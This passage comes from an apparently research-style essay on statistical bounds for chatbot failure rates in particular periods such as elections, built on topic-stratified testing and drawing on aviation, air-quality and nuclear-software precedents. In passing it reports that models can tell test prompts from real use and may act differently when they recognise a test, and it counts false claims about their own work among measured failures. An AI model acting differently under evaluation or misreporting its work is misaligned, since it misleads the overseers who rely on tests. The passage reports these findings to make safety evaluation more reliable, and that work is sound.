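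The arithmetic is similar to that for a chatbot's failure rate. With only a yearly average limit of 9 micrograms, one day could reach 9 × 365, or 3,285 micrograms, if the air were perfectly clean for the rest of the year. The 24-hour limit is about four times the yearly one, so it allows ordinary bad days but not months' worth of pollution in one week.

Even the EPA's daily limit allows about seven days a year above 35, because it applies to the 98th percentile of a year's daily readings, averaged over three years. States can also ask the EPA to disregard readings affected by exceptional events such as wildfires. A developer that copied the percentile rule could comply by meeting its weekly limit in 98% of weeks, even if it failed badly in election week. If it also excluded exceptional events, it would leave out the breaking-news surges that most need attention.

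A daily limit is harder to check for a chatbot than for air pollution. An air monitor measures a day's concentration directly, so checking a daily limit takes little more work than checking a yearly one. But showing that a chatbot's failure rate was below 1 in 100,000 on a single day takes 300,000 prompts.

Residents also differ from chatbot users in their exposure. The same residents breathe the air every day, so the yearly average roughly describes what each of them inhales. Someone who uses a chatbot only in election week faces a risk that the yearly average failure rate doesn't describe, so a period bound matters more to that user than a daily pollution limit does to a year-round resident.

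The EPA also had decades of health research to draw on when it chose its two limits, but there is no comparable research on how much more harm wrong voting answers do when they all arrive within two weeks. Enforcement is also slow. States and counties have years to meet the new yearly limit, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). Air pollution rules are a precedent for having two limits, but they don't help a developer choose the numbers.

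### Average and specific risk in aviation

Aviation regulators distinguish between the average risk of flying an aircraft type and the risk while one aircraft is in a dangerous state. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, FAA guidance limits the average probability to about one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer predicts how many such failures will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of that type, then divides by their total flight hours. This average is like a yearly bound, except that it covers decades.

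The FAA (2006) defined specific risk as the risk to an aircraft under certain conditions, for example after a latent failure. A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it happens, such as a failure in a backup system that the crew doesn't normally use. The average risk can stay low while a few aircraft fly with no working backup.

FAA guidance contains a calculation with the same form as *U*/*v*. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, and the first is present but undetected with a probability of 1 in 1,000. To keep the average at one in a billion per flight hour, the risk of the second failure can be at most one in a million per hour:

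10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

If the undetected failure were present only one hour in 10 million, the average limit alone would permit a 1% chance of catastrophe during that hour. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, adds two limits for catastrophes that need two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Manufacturers must still meet the average limit, but they must also keep the remaining risk after a hidden failure to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and the probability that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000. The European Union adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

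Experts disagreed about these extra limits. The working group that recommended consistent criteria in 2010 recorded seven dissenting opinions on latent failures. It stressed the advantage of using the same criteria for every system but did not identify a measurable safety benefit. The FAA later gave a safety reason as well, saying that design standards that didn't sufficiently control latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents. A developer deciding whether to add period bounds would face a similar disagreement, with less evidence from past accidents to settle it.

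However, specific risk usually concerns the state of one aircraft, so it is a poor match for a season. The working group did not regard crosswinds, gusts or turbulence on their own as a specific risk of concern, and the rule sets no separate limit for the winter or the holiday rush. A chatbot that has lost one of its safeguards would be a closer counterpart. ChatGPT's answers to voting-advice questions stopped citing Democracy Works after the midterms, and a developer could set a separate bound for periods when a source like that is missing.

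The two fields also rely on different evidence. Under the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate of one in a billion per flight hour by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, and the FAA expects them to support the numbers with engineering judgment. A developer can't divide a language model into parts with known, independent failure rates, so it must rely much more on sampled replies.

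Developers can still borrow the idea of limiting how long a fault lasts. A manufacturer can meet the 1-in-1,000 limit by checking a backup more often, so that a hidden failure has less time to do damage. Similarly, a developer could check its chatbot's answers on registration deadlines every morning in the weeks before an election. If it corrected each error it found, a wrong deadline that might have lasted two weeks would last about a day.

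## Dividing the test prompts by topic and by period

Bounding the failure rate separately for each period takes 300,000 prompts per period. Testing each topic once and weighting the results by each period's topic shares uses fewer prompts overall. The same set of prompts then gives a bound for election week, exam weeks and the rest of the year, as long as the failure rate within each topic stays the same across periods. Checking that condition, which holds better for some topics than for others, is the hardest part of the method.

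### One test for every mix

The argument that gave simultaneous bounds for periods also works for topics. Let *n*ₖ be the number of prompts on topic *k* and *f*ₖ the failure rate within it. As before, a clean test supports the claim that the expected number of failures in the whole test is at most 3:

Σₖ *n*ₖ · *f*ₖ ≤ 3

The combinations of topic failure rates that satisfy this inequality form a joint confidence region, so called because it limits all the rates together.

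In a period with topic shares *s*ₖ, the overall failure rate is Σₖ *s*ₖ · *f*ₖ. Each term equals (*s*ₖ/*n*ₖ) · (*n*ₖ · *f*ₖ), and no ratio *s*ₖ/*n*ₖ exceeds the largest one, so

*F* ≤ maxₖ(*s*ₖ/*n*ₖ) · Σₖ *n*ₖ · *f*ₖ ≤ 3 · maxₖ(*s*ₖ/*n*ₖ)

The worst case puts every failure the test allows into the topic with the fewest prompts relative to its share of traffic. The confidence region depends only on the test prompts, and the tester applies the traffic shares afterwards. If the true rates lie inside the region, the bound holds for every mix at once, including mixes nobody had thought of before the test, so the tester needs no Bonferroni correction.

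Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked this out for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, testers ran such software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The usual calculation requires each kind of emergency to appear in the test in the same proportion as it will occur at the plant, but operators don't know those proportions exactly.

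Their example has 3,000 tests with no failures, spread over five kinds of emergency. The rarest kind makes up 0.2% of the total and gets six tests. If its share rose by 10 percentage points, the bound would go from 1 failure per 1,000 emergencies to 51. An exact calculation gives 40, because the simple formula gives too high a bound when a topic has few tests. With 300 extra tests on that kind, a 10-point rise in any kind would raise the bound to at most 2.3 per 1,000.

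There are two tempting shortcuts. A tester could bound each topic separately, multiply by its share and add up the results. This is safe but wasteful. With thirty topics and prompts in proportion to traffic, the sum is thirty times the bound from the joint region. The other shortcut is an older formula, 3 · Σₖ *s*ₖ²/*n*ₖ, which Bishop and Povyakalo show can be far too low. In their example it gives about 6 per 1,000, against a true bound of 40. (They print 2, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.)

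### How many prompts each topic needs

To keep the bound below a target *U* in every period, the tester needs 3 · *s*ₖ/*n*ₖ to stay below *U* for every topic, even when that topic's share is at its largest. The number of prompts for topic *k* is therefore

*n*ₖ = 3 · (largest share of topic *k* in any period) / *U*

Suppose sensitive topics, such as voting and self-harm, make up 1.5% of requests normally and 5% in event weeks, so everything else makes up at most 98.5%. For a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the sensitive topics need 0.05 × 300,000 = 15,000 prompts and the others need 0.985 × 300,000 = 295,500. The total is 310,500, which is 3.5% more than a yearly test of 300,000.

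An ordinary yearly test would have included only 4,500 prompts on sensitive topics. If all of them passed, the bound for an event week would be 3 × 0.05/4,500, or 3.3 in 100,000. The extra 10,500 prompts lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

The same rule works for any number of topics and periods. In the next example, all the shares are invented.

| Topic | Ordinary weeks | Exam weeks | Election fortnight | Midwinter | Largest share | Prompts |
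|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 10% | 18% | 10% | 10% | 18% | 54,000 |
| Health | 5% | 4.5% | 5% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 19,800 |
| Elections | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 15,000 |
| Everything else | 84.5% | 77% | 80% | 82.9% | 84.5% | 253,500 |

The largest shares add up to 114.1%, so the test takes 342,300 prompts, 14.1% more than the yearly test. Bounding the four periods separately would take 1.2 million. The extra 14.1% comes only from topics whose share changes between periods, however many topics there are.

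Automated judges may miss more failures on some topics than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore divides prompts and replies into groups, estimates the judge's error rates in each, and combines the groups' failure rates using their shares. If the judge catches 80% of the failures on sensitive topics, a test with no detected failures would need 15,000/0.8 = 18,750 prompts on those topics to give the same bound.

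### After one failure

If one of the 310,500 replies fails, the exact calculation replaces 3 with 4.74, and the bound in every period rises from 1 to 1.6 in 100,000. After two failures, it is 2.1 in 100,000.

A tester who expects a failure can plan a test of about 491,000 prompts, which would meet the target with one failure. The tester has to choose that size beforehand, because adding prompts only after seeing a failure gives the model a second chance to pass and raises the risk of error above 5%.

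This bound uses only the total count, so it is the same whichever topic the failure was on. Bounding the two groups of topics separately would take the topic into account, but the result would be looser here. If the failure was on a sensitive topic, separate bounds with a Bonferroni correction add up to about 3 in 100,000 for an event week.

The failure's topic does affect the best estimate. If the one failure is among the 15,000 sensitive prompts, the estimated overall rate is about 0.1 per 100,000 in ordinary weeks and 0.33 in event weeks. If it is among the other prompts, the estimate is about 0.33 in both kinds of week. A developer should publish the topic of each failure, since readers can't work it out from the bound.

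The developer will presumably want to fix the fault, and the fix creates a new system. Bishop and Povyakalo write that in the nuclear case, engineers have to correct the software and test it again from scratch. A chatbot developer who keeps the old results after a patch is assuming that the patch broke nothing else.

### Are failure rates within topics stable?

The method allows the shares to change but assumes that each *f*ₖ stays the same from one period to the next.

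Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024, to estimate the models' failure rates on ChatGPT. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent ChatGPT traffic. A factor of 2.4 is surprisingly small, given that the users, the topics and the service were all different. But these rates cover all topics together, so changes within individual topics could have cancelled out.

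The election evidence suggests the opposite. When the 2024 result came in, users began taking stances roughly twice as often, even in political conversations that weren't about the election. After the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT recommended candidates far more often than before. When France called its snap election, the right answer to a question about the next vote changed within an evening.

The problem is even worse for breaking news, because an error about a fresh event can affect everyone who asks and then disappear within hours. It therefore makes little sense to assume a single stable failure rate for "news". That assumption is probably fine for recipes, algebra or old novels, but the tester has to check it for elections.

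Dividing a topic more finely can help. If political conversations with a stated opinion count as a separate topic, a rise in their share becomes a mix shift. Suppose politics makes up 4% of traffic, and the share of political conversations with a stated opinion rises from 8.2% to 16.7%. The largest shares of the two parts add up to 4.34% of traffic, so the split requires only about 1,000 extra prompts. But narrow topics have volatile shares. If every news story were its own topic, the largest shares would add up to many times 100%, and most of next year's stories would be missing from the list.

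The same labelling model must sort both the test prompts and the traffic. Its mistakes then do no harm by themselves, because the arithmetic works for any division of requests, even one that puts some in the wrong category. The mistakes matter if they change over time. In the validation sample for Zu's study, human readers judged that 23% of the messages the model labelled political were not political. If such mislabelled messages were mostly fiction in spring and mostly history homework in autumn, the failure rate under the label "political" could change even if nothing changed in politics.

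### Why rare failures can't show it

The obvious check is to run the safety test in both periods and compare the results. When failures are rare, this hardly ever works.

Suppose the failure rate on sensitive topics is 1 in 100,000 in ordinary weeks and five times that in event weeks. The tester has 15,000 ordinary prompts and collects 3,000 new ones during the event. Each set has an 86% chance of producing no failures, so there is a 74% chance that the tester sees no failures in either set, even though the rate has risen fivefold.

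To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the failure rate, a tester needs enough prompts to expect about 18 failures in the ordinary sample and 36 in the event sample. The rarer the failure, the more prompts this takes. The first rate in the table is the October result for seven chatbots, and the middle three are the ones Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT's traffic with GPT-5.4.

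| Kind of failure | Failures per 100,000 replies | Prompts needed from each period |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated answer on voting logistics | 13,900 | About 100 |
| Stating as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is not | 322 | 5,600 |
| Hateful content | 39 | 46,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 490,000 |
| A failure at the target rate | 1 | 1.8 million |

A tester can use a few hundred questions to check whether answers about voting get worse before an election, though more are needed if many of the questions concern the same facts. Directly checking whether replies about self-harm get worse in January would take an enormous sample.

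### What can show it

A rise in common errors can be a warning sign for rarer ones. If the share of wrong dates doubles in election week, the tester should doubt that rarer and more serious failures have stayed the same. A steady share of wrong dates is weaker evidence that those failures are steady too, because different failures don't always move together. Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, misstatements about tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while false claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8. Unsafe help with self-harm fell slightly while hateful content doubled. Those changes came with a new model, and seasonal changes may be more uniform, but nobody seems to have checked. The best substitute for measuring a rare failure is to measure a milder version of the same fault, such as a self-harm reply that is safe but leaves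 out a crisis line.

The comparison also needs fresh prompts from the period, with the model held fixed. Williams and colleagues did something close to this, but for all traffic together. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its predecessor's time and from its own in the same test environment, so that any difference came from the conversations. A tester checking stability would run the comparison separately for each topic and mark the replies against the facts as they stood on the day of each question.

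Prompts written by hand are a poor replacement for either sample. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the items in every traditional test and labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. A model may behave differently on prompts it can identify as tests. If users wrote the ordinary prompts and testers wrote the event prompts, a difference in the model's behaviour between the two sets could reflect how artificial the event prompts looked.

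Prompts that developers have selected for difficulty are also unreliable for predicting whether the rate of disallowed content will rise or fall from one model to the next. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, these prompts predicted the direction correctly seven times, compared with 12 times for replayed ordinary traffic.

A stability check rarely ends with a clean yes. Suppose 40 of 2,000 ordinary voting questions get a wrong answer, and 46 of 2,000 from the election fortnight. The best estimate is a rise of 15%, and the data rule out a doubling but not a rise of half. The tester can build that doubt into the bound. If the failure rate on topic *k* may be up to *g*ₖ times as high in the event period as in the test, the bound becomes

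3 · maxₖ(*g*ₖ · *s*ₖ/*n*ₖ)

Allowing for a doubling on the sensitive topics requires 30,000 prompts instead of 15,000. The whole test then takes 325,500 prompts, 8.5% more than the yearly test. This small increase protects against moderate change, but not against the French case, where *g* had no sensible limit.

### Sampling one topic in one period

If the check fails for a topic in some period, the tester should sample that topic separately in that period. The formula doesn't need to change, because "sensitive topics in event weeks" can count as a separate topic whose share is zero for the rest of the year.

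In the first example, sensitive topics then need 4,500 prompts from ordinary weeks and 15,000 from event weeks, and the other topics need 295,500 as before, for a total of 315,000. Covering the event weeks this way takes 15,000 extra prompts, rather than the 300,000 needed for a complete period bound, because the tester still relies on recipes and code staying stable.

The drawback is that the 15,000 prompts don't exist until the event has begun, so a developer can't have the result beforehand. For an election, the developer could collect questions when early voting opens and have a result in time for the last few days, but it would have to assume that the last days resemble the first. A bound computed after the vote would be too late to protect anyone in that election, but the public could still learn from it what happened. Clustered failures would also weaken the bound.

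### Stress mixes for unscheduled events

The developer doesn't know when an attack or an earthquake will happen and has no prompts for it, but can still calculate how a surge would affect the bound.

The developer starts with the largest surge in its own records, adds a margin and recomputes the bound. A developer without records could start from June 2025, when war requests on Grok roughly tripled. Suppose news questions are normally 2% of traffic and tripled to 6% in the largest past surge. Adding a 50% margin raises their share to 9% in the stress mix. A yearly test would contain 6,000 news prompts, and if all of them passed, the bound under the stress mix would be 3 × 0.09/6,000, or 4.5 in 100,000. Another 21,000 news prompts, if they also all passed, would lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

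The margin is necessary because the next surge may be larger than any before it. If surges are equally likely to come in any order of size, the chance of this after *m* surges is 1/(*m* + 1), which is 10% after nine. The chance is probably higher than this because more people are turning to chatbots for news.

When an event arrives, the developer can replace the stress mix with the actual mix. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a large company could afford to measure each topic's share of traffic every day. Anthropic already uses Clio to look for unexpected problems before major world events. However, to protect privacy, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, so it may miss the first hours of a surge.

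A stress mix accounts only for changes in each topic's share of traffic. If news makes up 9% of requests, and the chatbot has a central fact wrong and so answers one news question in ten falsely, 900 of every 100,000 requests fail. A bound of 1 in 100,000 can't cover that situation, however many old news prompts were used to calculate it. The developer should state that the bound excludes facts newer than the test.

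### One event is one draw

The same problem affects scheduled events from one year to the next. Suppose a developer samples 15,000 voting questions in the two weeks before the 2026 midterms and finds no failures. That bounds the failure rate on voting questions in those two weeks at 20 in 100,000. It doesn't bound the rate in 2028, when there will be different candidates, different rules and probably a different model. Sampling more prompts from 2026 would only tighten the bound for that year.

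For a claim about future elections, the unit of sampling is the election. An election counts as bad if the failure rate on voting questions during it exceeds some limit. If none of *m* past elections was bad, and each was an independent draw from the same kind of election, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one is bad is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

| Past elections, none of them bad | Upper bound on the chance that the next is bad |
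|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

One good election is therefore almost no evidence by itself about how the next will go. Federal elections happen every two years, so observing 59 of them would take more than a century.

*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) analyses a benchmark whose questions are grouped into subjects, and the subjects into four broad domains. It treats the four domains as fixed, to avoid estimating how domains vary in general from only four of them. A developer with records of two election fortnights has the same problem and should make claims only about those two. Zu likewise limits the result-call finding to one event and leaves open whether other electorates would react the same way.

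Testers can sample more than one election every two years, because state primaries, local elections and votes in other countries also produce questions about deadlines and candidates. A tester with 15,000 prompts would learn more about future elections by using 300 in each of 50 votes than by using all of them in one. The bound on each vote's failure rate would then be loose, and a school-board election may be a poor guide to a presidential one. Still, failures that recur in small elections are likely to occur in a large one, and the developer would have found them early.

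### Pooling across periods

Partial pooling is a compromise between testing each period separately and lumping them all together. It pulls each period's estimate towards the average of all periods, more strongly when the period has little data. Several research teams now recommend it for language model tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for it from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) finds that it gives steadier estimates than either extreme when some groups have more data than others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it so that estimates for narrow subjects with few test questions also draw on data from related subjects.

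The derivation in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) shows how it works. If a period's own result is *Z*, with sampling variance *σ*², and the true rates of the periods vary around an average *μ* with variance *τ*², the pooled estimate is

*μ* + *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) · (*Z* − *μ*)

Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of questions wrong on average, and the true rate varies between periods with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If it got 10 of 200 questions wrong in exam week, the pooled estimate for that week is 2.9%, compared with the observed rate of 5%. With 100 errors in 2,000 questions, the pooled estimate would be 4.4%, because the larger sample gives the week's data more weight.

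Pooling is sensible for common errors. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared pooled models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with the pooled models than with the bootstrap.

Partial pooling breaks down for rare failures. The tester has to estimate *τ*², the variance in failure rates between periods, from the differences observed. When every period shows zero failures, the estimate is zero and the method pools completely. An election week with 1,000 clean prompts supports a bound of 300 in 100,000 alone. Pooled with 299,000 clean prompts from the rest of the year, it gets a bound of 1 in 100,000, but the improvement comes entirely from prompts outside election week. A fully Bayesian version avoids setting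 *τ*² to exactly zero, but its answer then depends mainly on what the tester assumed about *τ*² beforehand. Pooling is best kept for the stability check, where there are enough errors to estimate how much periods differ.

### Importance weighting

The correction that Li and colleagues offer for mild shifts in traffic is generally called importance weighting. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of it for very rare failures, in which the tester would oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling.

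*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shows how well this can work on a fixed set of data. It shrinks a benchmark for detecting money laundering by keeping every illicit transaction and every hard legitimate one, then sampling the easy legitimate ones and giving them more weight. At all 12 sizes tried, the smaller set reproduced the full set's scores almost exactly. The paper's confidence intervals apply only to the predictions already made, not to future runs or new populations such as next year's election traffic.

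Weighting also doesn't help when there are no failures, because zero times any weight is zero. With very few failures, the estimate can vary widely. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a single failure among the six tests of the rarest emergency would count 51 times after the 10-point rise. Dividing the prompts by largest share keeps the weights small, because every topic has enough prompts for the mixes that the tester planned for.

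### A model statement of results

To recompute the bound for another mix, a reader needs the number of prompts and failures on each topic, and the largest share that each topic's sample can cover. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that averaging can hide how a model does in particular domains, which is another reason to publish the topics separately. A developer could also follow *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to label expressions of grievance, and make claims about a whole population only from a random sample or from a sample reweighted to a named population.

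Here is how a developer might report the test of 310,500 prompts. The results are invented.

> Version 3 of the assistant, with web search on, answered 310,500 requests from the past twelve months, at most one from each conversation. We drew 15,000 at random from requests on sensitive topics (voting, self-harm and medicines) and 295,500 at random from all others. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Neither group contained a failure, defined as a reply that could lead a user to lose a vote or suffer serious physical harm. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 requests in any period when sensitive topics make up between 1.5% and 5% of traffic. It is below 20 in 100,000 on sensitive topics alone, and would be below 1.8 in 100,000 overall in a surge that took those topics to 9% of traffic. These figures assume that the judges missed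 no failures and that failure rates within topics do not change between periods. If the judges missed one failure in five, every figure would be a quarter higher. In a check on voting questions, 40 of 2,000 answers from ordinary weeks contained a factual error, compared with 46 of 2,000 from the fortnight before the election. This rules out a doubling of such errors but not a 50% rise. There was no similar check for self-harm or medicines. The bound does not apply to later versions, to events after the sample was drawn, or to the next election, because the voting check covered only one election.
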